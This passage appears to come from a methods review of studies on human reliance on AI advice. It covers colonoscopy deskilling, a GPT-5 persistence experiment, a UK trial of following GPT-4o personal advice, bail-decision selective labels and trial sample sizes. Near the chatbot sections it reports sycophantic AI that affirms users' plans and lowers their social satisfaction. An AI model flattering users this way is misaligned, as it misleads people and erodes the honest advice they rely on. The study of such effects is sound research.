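Budzyń and colleagues use the same figures to suggest that earlier randomized trials may have exaggerated AI's benefit because using AI had made the endoscopists worse on unassisted cases. Comparing only the later months would show AI raising detection by about 3 points, although detection with AI was about 3 points lower than before it was introduced. Raji and Liu object similarly to the Dane County trial, in which the judge's advised cases may have affected the others. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, replies that Budzyń and colleagues' suggestion is hard to support without checking whether the endoscopists in each trial's control group had used AI.

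Even if the endoscopists did miss more adenomas, something other than AI could have caused it. The study has no comparison group of centers without AI over the same months, so it can't separate the effect of AI from whatever else changed that winter. Detection rates can also change without AI. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) reports a small but statistically significant fall, from 51.8% to 51.1%, at 97 US veterans' facilities that had not yet received AI. That is much smaller than the 6-point fall at the four centers, but an average over 97 facilities will vary less than one over four.

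Workload is one possible cause. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. But these figures count only diagnostic colonoscopies, some of which presumably replaced suspended screening appointments, so the total workload may have risen by much less. Knowing how long the endoscopists spent inspecting the bowel would help settle this, but as Zhou notes, the study doesn't report it.

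Zhou also finds it unclear whether the later patients were randomly assigned to go with or without AI. But even random assignment would have made these two groups comparable only to each other, not to the patients of the previous autumn.

Even if exposure to AI does lower unassisted detection, the cause may not be a loss of skill. Osmani doubted that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months and suggested that they might have changed their habits instead. In a letter replying to the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose "skill reallocation", in which endoscopists who expect the AI to spot polyps put less effort into looking for them and more into other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole lining. This could be harmless if they still found the dangerous growths.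 In colonoscopies done without AI, the number of advanced adenomas found per procedure was almost the same before and after exposure to AI (0.062 and 0.063), but the confidence interval is wide enough to include a rise or fall of about half.

In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov are more worried, especially about trainees. They cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which endoscopists' eyes moved less across the screen when the AI was on, as if the endoscopists were waiting for it to mark something. That experiment doesn't show that they also search less when the AI is off. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and colleagues call their work "hypothesis-generating" and say that trials are needed to show whether the effect is real.

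### Later results from Norway and Japan

Pedersen and colleagues followed 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics between November 2021 and June 2025. Each worked without AI, then with it, then without it again, and aimed to do at least 100 colonoscopies in each phase. The seven less experienced endoscopists had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies before the study, and the other six had done more. The table shows how often the endoscopists found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, a measure that Norway uses because it doesn't require laboratory analysis.

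| | Before AI | With AI | After AI removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly better or worse after losing the AI than before receiving it. For the experienced endoscopists, the odds ratio was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The interval is consistent with a fall of about 5 percentage points, but it excludes an effect as large as the one in Poland (odds ratio 0.69).

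Both results may be right. When researchers measured their unassisted work, the Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be temporary and disappear once endoscopists stop using the AI. But the experienced Norwegians found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill. The Norwegian measure also excludes the smallest polyps, which an endoscopist who had stopped searching carefully might miss first.

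Like the Polish study, the Norwegian study had no comparison group that never used AI. The less experienced endoscopists were still learning, and the last phase came on average 17 months after the first, so ordinary improvement could have hidden some deskilling. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

Kudo, Ide and colleagues, in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, found no decline either. A Japanese hospital put AI in half of its endoscopy rooms, and the researchers compared 2,356 patients examined with it from 2021 to 2023 against 2,356 similar patients examined without it. In the rooms without AI, endoscopists with high initial detection rates maintained them, and those with low initial rates showed no significant change. Pedersen and colleagues warn that ordinary learning over three years could have confounded this result too.

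A steady adenoma detection rate can also hide a change in which growths endoscopists find. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter in *Endoscopy*, which also published the Japanese study, points out that endoscopists in the study found invasive cancer more than twice as often without AI as with it. It suggests that the AI may distract them with trivial polyps. The study matched patients rather than randomizing them, so the groups may have differed in ways the matching missed.

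### Fifteen minutes with GPT-5

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three online experiments with random assignment, which the colonoscopy studies of deskilling lacked. Participants solved fraction problems or answered reading-comprehension questions, and some could consult GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given GPT-5 the answers to the fraction problems in advance. After 5 to 12 problems, they removed the assistant without warning, and everyone attempted the same three problems unaided. Each session took about 13 to 15 minutes.

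| Experiment | Participants analyzed | Solved, AI removed | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, AI removed | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but those with AI could meet this requirement by copying its answers. Together with an attention check, the rule removed 26% of the control group and only 3% of the AI group, so more of the weaker participants stayed in the AI group. The second experiment screened people with a test before anyone had AI, and the gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6. The difference in skipping, which is the evidence for reduced persistence, was no longer significant in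 that experiment, but it was significant in the reading experiment.

In the second experiment, 61% of those with AI said they had mainly used it to get answers. This group solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for people who had asked for hints and 89% for those who hadn't used it. People chose how to use the assistant, so these gaps may reflect differences between the people. The groups had done about equally well beforehand, but that comparison used only three easy problems.

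The experiments show that losing an AI can lower unassisted performance compared with never having had one (a negative skilling effect), but they are much weaker evidence about endoscopists. The control group practiced on every problem while many people in the AI group copied answers, so part of the gap is probably practice that the AI group missed. An endoscopist with 28 years' experience has already had that practice. Participants also lost no money by skipping a problem, whereas an endoscopist who stops looking may miss a cancer. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after removing the AI, so they don't know whether the effect would last even a few hours.

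*Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (De Jong, 2026) makes a similar point about research on AI-assisted decisions in general. Most studies last one session, and the longer ones, including Kahr and colleagues' interviews with logistics experts, examine trust and reliance rather than whether people can still reason well alone.

The experiments help to interpret the Polish result. Participants can hardly have forgotten how to add fractions in 15 minutes, yet they did worse and sometimes gave up more readily. Unassisted performance can therefore drop quickly without any loss of an established skill, which makes Osmani's suggestion about habits more plausible.

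### A comparison that would identify deskilling

The Norwegian design would be much more informative with a second group of endoscopists randomly assigned to work without AI throughout. Both groups would gain experience and see similar changes in their patients. Suppose the detection rate fell from 28% to 26% over the study among endoscopists who never had AI, while the unassisted rate fell from 28% to 23% among those who had used it for several months. In a before-and-after comparison, the whole 5-point fall would appear to result from using AI, but only 3 points would.

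To measure how AI affects endoscopists' skills, hospitals would have to randomize endoscopists or whole centers, because switching the AI on and off by day, as in Poland, exposes everyone to it. The veterans' study shows this is possible on a large scale. Researchers randomly chose which facilities received AI first, and detection there rose from 50.7% to 54.9%. But Dominitz and colleagues say the effect on skills "remains undetermined". Researchers could measure it by switching the AI off at the facilities that had used it and comparing their unassisted detection rates with those of facilities still waiting for it.

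To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, such a trial would need about 820 unassisted colonoscopies per group after the AI was removed. Detecting a fall half as large would take about 3,400 per group. The true numbers would be higher, because results from the same endoscopist tend to be similar.

Researchers would also have to keep measuring after the AI was switched off. A drop in detection that disappeared within a week would suggest a change of habit, while one that lasted months would look more like lost skill. If they recorded the video, independent reviewers could count the polyps that appeared on screen but the endoscopist missed, a measure that depends less on how many polyps the patients have.

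Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals schedule regular practice with the AI off and track performance separately with and without it. This would give hospitals some warning of a decline, but to find out whether the AI had caused it, they would still need to compare their endoscopists with others who had never used AI. Those endoscopists will be harder to find as more hospitals adopt AI.

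## People following a chatbot's personal advice

The endoscopists used AI because their hospitals had installed it, whereas people who ask a chatbot about their health or marriage choose to do so and live with the results themselves. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, that tested whether people act on such advice and whether they feel better afterward.

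### One conversation in nine versions

The researchers recruited 2,302 adults online in July 2025, a sample broadly representative of the UK population. Participants chose a topic (health, careers or relationships), answered 16 questions about it, such as whether their career had stalled, and then talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. About 95% of them (2,190) completed a follow-up survey two to three weeks later.

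The software randomly assigned each participant to one of nine groups. The control group talked about a hobby or interest. The other eight groups discussed a personal issue, each with a different combination of three variations in the model's instructions. The model received either a brief safety instruction or a long list of good professional practices. It could give any kind of advice or had to suggest specific steps. It also either had personal information about the participant or did not.

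The personalized model's instructions included the participant's demographic details, questionnaire scores and answers about their problem. The "non-personalized" model still received the participant's answer to a question about the chosen topic, so the trial compared advice based on a lot of background information with advice based on a little. Unlike many commercial chatbots, neither version had access to earlier conversations.

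A second AI model checked every reply and made GPT-4o rewrite any that looked harmful. Potentially harmful messages made up 0.09% of the total and would have reached 22 participants without the filter. The trial therefore shows how people respond to mostly sensible advice, but not whether they would have rejected bad advice.

### Following advice on serious problems

At follow-up, 75.6% of people who had discussed a personal issue said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of those who had discussed a hobby. Personalization raised the rate from 73.6% to 77.7%, though the 95% interval for this difference runs from almost zero to 8 percentage points. The other two changes to the instructions, one of which told the model to suggest concrete steps, had no detectable effect on the rate.

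People reported following advice most often when their problem was of intermediate severity, but 62% of those who rated their problem as very severe also reported following it. The researchers had GPT-4o rate the stakes of the most important advice in each conversation, based on how consequential it was, how hard it would be to reverse and how long it would take. Even when the stakes were high or very high, more than 60% of people reported following the advice.

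Luettgau and colleagues' evidence is too weak to support their conclusion that people did not adjust their reliance to the stakes. They estimate that people followed advice slightly less when the stakes were higher, and the interval only just includes zero. The stakes rating also covers only the most important advice in the conversation, which may not be the advice the person followed. If the chatbot told someone to leave her job and update her résumé, the conversation would count as high-stakes, but she could update her résumé, stay in the job and truthfully report that she had followed the advice.

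### Well-being after the conversation and weeks later

Participants answered questionnaires on mood, anxiety, physical symptoms, work and social life before the conversation, immediately after it and at follow-up. The researchers combined 90 of the questionnaire items into one well-being score. The table compares how much each group's score had changed since before the conversation, with 95% intervals for the differences between groups. A difference of 1 would be roughly one standard deviation.

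| Comparison | Immediately after | Two to three weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Personal advice compared with hobby chat | −0.09 (−0.15 to −0.03) | −0.02 (−0.07 to 0.04) |
| Personalized advice compared with hobby chat | −0.07 (−0.13 to −0.01) | 0.00 (−0.06 to 0.06) |
| Followed personal advice compared with did not | 0.05 (0.01 to 0.09) | 0.11 (0.06 to 0.15) |
| Followed hobby advice compared with did not | 0.13 (0.03 to 0.24) | 0.17 (0.06 to 0.28) |

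People who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse immediately afterward than people who had discussed a hobby, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. Luettgau and colleagues write in their results that discussing a problem made people feel worse, but in their discussion section they write that people felt temporarily better whatever the topic. The difference between the groups doesn't show which description is right, because it doesn't show whether either group felt better or worse than before the conversation.

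An experiment that ended with the conversation would have recorded the hobby group's lift and people's intentions to follow the advice, but not how quickly the lift faded or whether people later reported following the advice. Those who had said they intended to follow it were much more likely to report doing so, though some may have wanted their second answer to be consistent with the first.

People who followed the advice had better well-being at follow-up than those who did not, but following it may not be the reason. They had already improved more by the end of the conversation, before they could act on the advice, and they may have been more motivated or optimistic to begin with. The same pattern appeared in the hobby group.

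The advice doesn't seem to have harmed a subgroup of participants whose decline was lost in the averages. In every condition, about 6 to 8% of participants rose above the usual screening threshold for depression or anxiety, or had clearly worse symptoms. The rates were similar for personal advice and hobby chat.

Well-being may be too broad a measure to detect the effect of a single piece of advice. If the advice lowered a worried person's answers to the two anxiety questions by one point each and changed nothing else, a simple average of all 90 items would improve by only about 0.02 points. The researchers also asked directly whether the advice had made people feel better, and the advice and hobby groups gave similar answers. However, the question referred to "the advice you followed", so answers from people who hadn't followed any are hard to interpret.

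The trial also had no comparison group without a chatbot. Personal advice was no better for well-being than a chat about hobbies, but both could have been slightly better, or worse, than no conversation.

### How much of the following was influence

The 75.6% figure is a self-reported agreement rate, so it doesn't measure how much the advice changed what people did. Participants may have misremembered, or said yes because they thought the researchers wanted them to. The hobby group's 59.5% suggests that people say yes readily, although advice about a hobby may be easier to follow.

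Many people may also have taken the suggested steps anyway. Someone worried about her fitness has probably already thought of walking more. GPT-4o gave advice in most of its messages about personal issues, so each participant had many chances to do something it had mentioned. Suppose it made ten suggestions, and a person had an independent 10% chance of doing each one in the next few weeks without being told. She would then have a 65% chance of doing at least one (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and could report following the advice even if it had no influence on her.

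This problem also affects the personalization result. A model that has more information about someone can give more useful advice, but it can also suggest things that person was already likely to do. Either would make people more likely to report following the advice.

One finding suggests that the advice did have some influence. People were more likely to report following advice that had surprised them, and presumably they were less likely to have already planned to do what it recommended. But the researchers didn't randomize how surprising the advice was, so the people who found it surprising may have differed in other ways.

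A better test could use silent running, in which the chatbot writes advice for everyone based on their initial answers, but researchers show it to only half. At follow-up, researchers would ask both groups whether they had taken each suggested step, without mentioning where it came from. The difference between the two groups' answers would show the advice's net influence.

In an experiment with real money, people's ratings of advice did not match its effect on their decisions. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked roughly 420 people how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and the rest got no advice. People rated the AI as much more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisors (d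 = 0.92 and 0.91). But average donations did not differ significantly between the groups (£25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 with no advice).

The AI affirmed people's plans in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisors. Someone who planned to give £20, heard that £20 was reasonable and then gave £20 could truthfully say she had followed the advice, though it changed nothing. However, the experiment can't rule out an effect of the AI on donations. A rough calculation from the published statistics gives a 95% confidence interval from a £10 fall to a £1 rise, compared with no advice.

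Luettgau and colleagues contrast their high following rate with laboratory findings of algorithm aversion, but their trial had no human advisor for comparison. A yes-or-no answer about following advice is also not comparable to weight of advice, which measures how far someone moves toward a suggestion. Someone who is advised to exercise three times a week and goes from never exercising to once a week has moved only a third of the way, but she may still say she followed the advice.

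### Repeated advice that people seek for themselves

The trial meets only one of the three criteria for a longitudinal field study. The decisions were real, and the researchers asked about them weeks later, but they had arranged the conversations themselves. Each participant had only one conversation, so the trial can't show whether people come to rely on a chatbot more or less as they use it. Participants were also paid to have the conversation, whereas people outside a study consult a chatbot for their own reasons, such as chest pain.

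Two experiments in 2026 studied repeated conversations, although the researchers still arranged them. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, 992 people discussed an assigned relationship topic with a language model every day for five days. Depending on their group, the model remembered earlier sessions, had a summary of their survey answers, or had no personal information. Changes in how competent, useful and close the AI seemed came more from repeated use than from personalization, so a study of a single conversation couldn't detect them.

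Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, ran a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans. Those assigned to an AI discussed personal topics with it every other day. One version was sycophantic, agreeing with and supporting the user's views, while another was neutral. People with the sycophantic version were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent no less time with others. This small difference in one part of life might not have shown up in a broad well-being score.

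People also reported stronger intentions to act on the sycophantic AI's advice, but these intentions did not grow over the three weeks. Ibrahim and colleagues measured intentions after each session, so although their trial included many more conversations than the UK trial, it shows less about whether people later acted on the advice.

The study that best matches repeated, self-chosen use is much smaller. *More than Decision Support* (Cao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) followed 25 patients with various health conditions for four weeks as they used language models while seeking care. The patients returned to the models as their needs changed. They recorded their use and their thoughts about it in diaries, and the researchers then interviewed them.

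They used it to understand medical terms, prepare to talk to clinicians, get emotional support and help make decisions. It influenced decisions partly through their discussions with clinicians. A patient might ask a chatbot about a treatment, raise the answer with her doctor and leave with a plan that neither the chatbot nor the doctor had first suggested. If researchers asked her only whether she had followed the chatbot's advice, they would miss most of this influence.

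Cao and colleagues conclude that chatbots gave patients more power in their relationships with clinicians. The study had only 25 patients and no comparison group, so it can't show whether chatbots improved their decisions or health. Keeping a diary may also have made the patients think harder about the advice. The researchers told them at the start that the chatbot was no replacement for professional care, which might have made them more cautious than other users.

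Larger studies of people who chose to use a chatbot tend to concern companionship rather than advice. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained use of AI companions to lower well-being later. The associations are very small, and they could arise because people whose lives are getting worse keep returning to the chatbot.

Researchers can also look for the effects of advice in ordinary chat records, which avoids arranging conversations or asking people to keep diaries. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real-world conversations, counts an AI as having influenced an action only if the user says that the action has already happened and that the AI helped to prompt or shape it. Saying "I'm going to" do something doesn't count, and neither does having merely discussed the action with the AI. These rules exclude many of the doubtful cases that a yes-or-no survey would include. But they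 also miss everyone who takes the advice and never tells the chatbot, so chat records alone can't show how often people follow it.

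## Validity problems when the decisions have consequences

Chat records don't show when someone follows a chatbot's advice but never mentions it again. Court and child-protection records also have gaps, but these arise because the decision itself determines which outcomes researchers can see.

### Mistakes that nobody can observe

If a judge releases a defendant against a risk score's advice and police arrest him again before trial, her override looks like a mistake. If she detains a defendant whom the score recommended releasing, nobody can tell whether she was right. *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments* (2025), which analyzes New York bail decisions, notes that a detained defendant can't commit pretrial misconduct, whatever he would have done if released. Researchers call these selective outcomes, or selective labels. A court that judged overrides only by observed misconduct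 would therefore find mistakes only among the lenient ones.

*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) argues that standard corrections for missing outcomes, such as assuming that detained defendants would have behaved like released defendants with similar records, often fail even when researchers can see everything the decision-maker saw. One reason is that judges may detain almost everyone of a certain kind, which leaves few or no similar released people for comparison. Where experts consistently agree, the paper suggests using their decision in place of the missing outcome. That could help in building a better algorithm, but it is a poor way to test experts against one, because it assumes the experts are right whenever they agree.

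The correction is even less reliable if the judge noticed something that isn't in the record, such as a threat the defendant made in court. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that researchers can then calculate only a range of possible results. To get a single estimate, they have to assume that released and detained people with the same recorded facts would have behaved alike.

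### What random assignment can recover

When courts assign cases to judges at random, strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. Angelova and colleagues used differences in the judges' release rates to estimate how defendants would have behaved if judges had released everyone below a given risk score. In an invented example, one judge releases 80% of these defendants, and 12% of those released commit misconduct. Another releases 90%, and the rate is 14%. Extending this trend in a straight line gives an estimated rate of 16% if judges released everyone below that score.

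That last step is a guess about people whom even the lenient judge detained. A more cautious researcher could instead calculate bounds from the two extreme cases. The lenient judge released 90% of defendants and 14% of those committed misconduct, which is 12.6% of all defendants. The overall rate is therefore between 12.6%, if none of the detained defendants would have committed misconduct, and 22.6%, if all of them would have. Angelova and colleagues got similar results with straight lines, more flexible curves and bounds. Bounds are most useful when at least one judge releases nearly everyone in the group. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) develops such bounds for settings with many decision-makers.

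Ben-Michael and colleagues show that by randomizing the advice instead of the judge, researchers can measure how advice changes the number of mistakes, even though the total remains unknown. The figures below are invented.

| Outcome | Advice hidden (1,000 cases) | Advice shown (1,000 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Released, no misconduct | 560 | 590 |
| Released, misconduct | 140 | 130 |
| Detained, behavior unknown | 300 | 280 |

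Because the groups were formed at random, about the same number of people in each, *N*, would have behaved well if released. The judge needlessly detained *N* − 560 people without advice and *N* − 590 with it, so the advice prevented 30 needless detentions whatever *N* is. It also prevented 10 releases that ended in misconduct, so the judge made 40 fewer mistakes in total.

Comparing the judge with the algorithm alone is harder, because the algorithm never made the decisions. In Dane County, the judge's decision differed from the algorithm's hidden recommendation in 284 cases. In 195, the judge chose a signature bond where the algorithm recommended cash bail, and researchers could see how the defendants behaved. In the other 89, the judge imposed cash bail, so nobody knows how those defendants would have behaved on a signature bond.

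The missing 89 outcomes don't always matter. If 150 of the 195 had behaved well, the algorithm would have been wrong about 150 people and the judge about 45. Even if the judge was also wrong about all 89 others, the judge would have made 134 mistakes, fewer than the algorithm's 150. Ben-Michael and colleagues used bounds based on this logic to conclude that the algorithm alone would have done worse at predicting missed court dates and new violent crime.

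This method judges whether a decision was correct by how the defendant would have behaved on a signature bond. It therefore counts cash bail as correct for someone who would miss court with or without it, even though the bail did not prevent the absence. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and say that removing it would take stronger assumptions.

Where possible, a simpler approach is to choose an outcome that researchers can observe whatever the decision. Grimon and Mills used hospital records, which cover children whether or not the county investigated their families. In Nigeria, Abaluck and colleagues had a physician examine every patient, whatever the health worker had planned.

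### Proxy outcomes

Even an outcome that researchers can observe for everyone may not be the one that matters. Courts want to prevent crime but record arrests, and child-protection agencies want to prevent harm but record removals from home. Suppose 20 of every 100 people released in each of two neighborhoods commit a new crime, but police catch half of the offenders in the first neighborhood and a quarter in the second. The rearrest rates would be 10% and 5%. A judge who treated the two groups alike would be right about their risk of committing a new crime, but researchers relying on rearrests would conclude that she was ignoring a real difference in risk.

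Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, provide a framework for finding such problems. They distinguish five sources of bias in the outcomes that algorithms predict:

- Measurement error: the recorded outcome differs from the one people care about, as with arrests and crimes.
- Intervention effects: the decision changes the outcome. A family may avoid a crisis because the county helped it, and then appear in the data as a low-risk family.
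- Selective labels: some decisions prevent anyone from seeing the outcome.
- Selection bias: past decisions favored some kinds of people, so the data overrepresent them.
- Confounding: something missing from the data affected both the decision and the outcome, such as a caller's description of a child's injuries.

Measurement error can affect any task, but the other four problems arise only when the decision affects the outcome. An investigation can lead to a child's removal, so if screeners investigate more high-scoring families, the county will probably remove more children from those families. The score may then look more accurate simply because screeners followed it.

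A thought experiment called the Oracle Test can reveal a poor proxy. People imagine that the algorithm predicts its recorded outcome perfectly, then consider what would still worry them. A model that perfectly predicted a child's removal from home would still miss harm in families that nobody reports, so improving its accuracy would not solve that problem.

Researchers can also check whether their conclusion holds for several related outcomes. Angelova and colleagues got similar results when they counted only missed court dates, only new crimes or only new violent crimes, and when they weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society. Their result is therefore less likely to depend on one bad proxy, although all these measures would miss a crime that police never discovered.

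A short follow-up can also miss the harm a decision causes. Michigan Public (2026) describes a Nairobi clinician who credits AI Consult with helping her catch an infant's heart defect. If she had missed it, the damage might not have appeared within the 14 days that the Penda trial followed each patient. Longer follow-up would help, but researchers would lose contact with more patients, and newer software might replace the tool before the results arrived.

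### Which laboratory tasks resemble real ones

Researchers can use the same framework to judge whether a laboratory result is likely to apply at work. They first ask whether the real decision affects the outcome, then which of the five biases are likely to be present, and finally whether the laboratory task had the same features.

Guerdan and colleagues give the example of an experiment that tested whether people count jellybeans more accurately if they have to wait before seeing an algorithm's answer. A person's guess can't change the number of jellybeans, it is clear what the right answer means, and the person knows little that the algorithm doesn't. The result might therefore apply to someone estimating forest cover from satellite images, but it is less likely to apply to a judge deciding bail.

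Most of the literature covers only a small part of the problem. Guerdan and colleagues examined 72 experiments on people using algorithmic predictions. Of these, 66 assumed that the proxy the algorithm predicted was the real goal, that the person and the algorithm had the same information, and that decisions didn't affect outcomes. The other six dropped at least one of these assumptions, for instance by giving people who were estimating house prices information that the algorithm lacked. None of the 72 manipulated the effect of the decision on the outcome.

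Guerdan and colleagues found no experiment that tried to separate unjustified algorithm aversion from reasonable doubt about an algorithm that predicts the wrong thing. A screener who ignores a removal score because she cares about harm could look just like a participant who irrationally rejects a good forecast.

### Shared advice, turnover and monitoring

A field trial can also underestimate the effect of the advice if clinicians who have an advisor tell colleagues without one what they learned from it. If alerts prevent 10 errors per 100 visits, and clinicians without alerts learn enough from their colleagues to avoid 3, the measured benefit will be only 7.

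Agweyu and colleagues randomized clinical officers instead of patients because they thought an officer could not work as if she had never seen the alerts. They also excluded 306 patients who had seen officers from both groups, but they couldn't remove the effect of conversations between officers. Randomizing whole clinics would largely solve this problem, though Penda had only 16 clinics. Alternatively, a trial could give alerts to a quarter of the clinicians at some clinics and three-quarters at others. If clinicians without alerts do better where more of their colleagues have them, the difference indicates how much they are learning secondhand.

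Clinicians in the control group may consult chatbots of their own. Suppose 80% of those with the official tool use it, 30% of the control group use an equally good chatbot, and either one prevents 10 errors per 100 visits. The groups will then differ by only 5 errors per 100 visits. A manager deciding whether to install the tool needs this figure, but it understates the benefit of using a chatbot. Dividing 5 by the difference in use (0.8 − 0.3) gives the full 10, provided that access affects errors only through use.

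Staff turnover can look like a change in behavior, as it might in Virginia. If five workers follow the advice 80% of the time and five follow it 40% of the time, the average is 60%. If two of the skeptics are then replaced by workers who follow it 80% of the time, the average rises to 68%, although no individual's behavior has changed. Researchers should therefore follow individuals and report results separately for those who stayed. They should also count how many left each group, because if the tool drives out its critics, results from those who stayed will overstate its acceptance among the original staff.

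People may also work differently when they know they are being watched (the Hawthorne effect). If physicians will review every clinician's notes, all the clinicians may write more carefully. Monitoring the groups with and without alerts equally removes this effect from the comparison if it is the same in both groups, but not if monitoring makes clinicians more willing to follow alerts, since only one group receives them. Using records the clinic already keeps is less intrusive than special observation. Researchers could also tell a random half of the clinicians that managers will review their responses to alerts, then compare the two halves' responses.

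### Tools and rules that change during a study

Companies usually keep improving a tool after they install it. When Penda's staff tested AI Consult, they found that dismissing one red alert could make the software check a half-written section of the notes and produce another red alert. Korom and colleagues report that Penda fixed this, but the team was still adjusting the tool during the first month of the rollout.

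An update to an algorithmic advisor can make people's reliance seem to change. If clinicians receive 100 alerts and act on the 30 that are useful, they follow 30%. An update that removes 40 useless alerts raises the figure to 50%, even though the clinicians respond to each useful alert exactly as before.

Researchers can avoid this by keeping the same model and instructions throughout, but this can be unsafe. When Allegheny County discovered that its tool was displaying wrong scores, it could not reasonably have left the fault in place for a study. Researchers who have to allow updates should record the date of each one and keep randomizing, so that every version has its own comparison group.

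Other reforms can be introduced at the same time as the advisor. Kentucky's 2011 law combined the risk score with a new default of release without cash bail, so a change in releases could be due to either. In 2016, New York City began encouraging judges to use supervised release instead of bail for some defendants. A city that introduced a risk score in the same year as such a program could easily have credited the score with the program's effect.

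Courts can separate the effect of the score from that of a statewide reform by introducing the score at different times in randomly chosen districts, since the reform would affect all the districts at once. When one organization controls both changes, it can randomize them separately. Penda could have randomly assigned clinicians to receive alerts, coaching, both or neither, which would have shown whether coaching improved care by itself and whether it made the alerts more effective.

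### Willing sites, interested authors and old models

Sites that agree to a trial often differ from those that refuse. According to Korom and colleagues, Penda had used electronic records since 2017 and had already tried rule-based reminders. Within a year, these and other quality programs had raised adherence to guidelines from the national baseline of 40% to over 90%. A clinic still at 40% might benefit more from AI Consult because it has more mistakes to correct, or benefit less because it has nobody to maintain the software and coach the staff.

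Ideally, researchers would draw sites at random from all those that might adopt the tool, but few organizations can compel their sites to take part. The US veterans' health system came close when it randomly chose which facilities received colonoscopy AI first. Elsewhere, researchers can at least report which sites refused and how they differed from those that took part.

Companies that fund or help write a study of their own product have an interest in the result, and they can influence it without dishonesty through choices about what to measure. In the Penda rollout, physicians found that clinicians with alerts made 13% fewer treatment errors, while the reduction was 22% when assessed with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model. Korom and colleagues' abstract and OpenAI's announcement both gave the physicians' smaller figure. But readers have to trust that the researchers would have made the same choice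 if the physicians' figure had been the larger one.

Registering the main outcome and the analysis before the trial removes much of this doubt. Agweyu and colleagues registered their trial, though three of the 15 authors worked for Penda, which had developed the tool. Outsiders can't easily run a trial without help from the people who operate the system, but they can choose the outcome and analyze the data themselves.

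The model may be out of date by the time a careful trial is published. Agweyu and colleagues tested GPT-4o and enrolled their last patient on July 16, 2025. The NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre announced publication on June 26, 2026, more than 11 months later. In July 2025, Korom and colleagues had already named three better-performing OpenAI models that had not been available for their study.

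A more capable model is not necessarily a better advisor. Penda preferred GPT-4o to slower reasoning models because clinicians needed the alerts quickly. A hospital could run a newer model on stored notes, without showing clinicians the results, to see how its advice would differ from the older model's. This test would not show how clinicians would respond to the new advice, especially if they had already learned to ignore the older model.

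### How many patients a trial needs

Serious outcomes are often rare, so a trial needs a great many cases to detect a modest benefit. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, a common rule gives the number of patients in each group:

patients per group = 16*p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

Here *p* is the average rate of the outcome and *d* is the difference between the groups. If an advisor reduces treatment failures from 2.0% to 1.8%, *p* is 0.019 and *d* is 0.002, so the trial needs about 75,000 patients per group. Halving the benefit roughly quadruples the number of patients needed, because the rule divides by the square of *d*.

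The rule also assumes that patients' outcomes are independent. But patients who see the same clinician share her skills and habits, so the tenth patient adds less information than the first. To allow for this clustering, researchers multiply the number of patients by:

1 + (patients per clinician − 1) × within-clinician correlation

The Penda trial had about 91 patients per clinician. With an illustrative correlation of 0.01, the multiplier is 1 + 90 × 0.01, or 1.9. The table shows how much the multiplier depends on this correlation.

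| Within-clinician correlation | Multiplier | Patients per group | Clinicians per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 75,000 | 820 |
| 0.001 | 1.09 | 81,000 | 890 |
| 0.01 | 1.90 | 142,000 | 1,560 |
| 0.05 | 5.50 | 410,000 | 4,510 |

The Penda trial analyzed about 4,700 patients per group. If outcomes for patients in the same cluster had a correlation of 0.01, each group would provide as much information as about 2,500 independent patients, enough to detect a difference of roughly one percentage point.

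Running the trial for longer would not have solved the problem. Each additional patient a clinician sees adds less information, and 51 clinicians cannot provide more information than 5,100 independent patients (51 divided by the intraclass correlation of 0.01). A trial that needs 75,000 independent patients per group would require at least 750 clinicians in each group, even if every clinician treated an unlimited number of patients, and no network the size of Penda's could run that trial alone.

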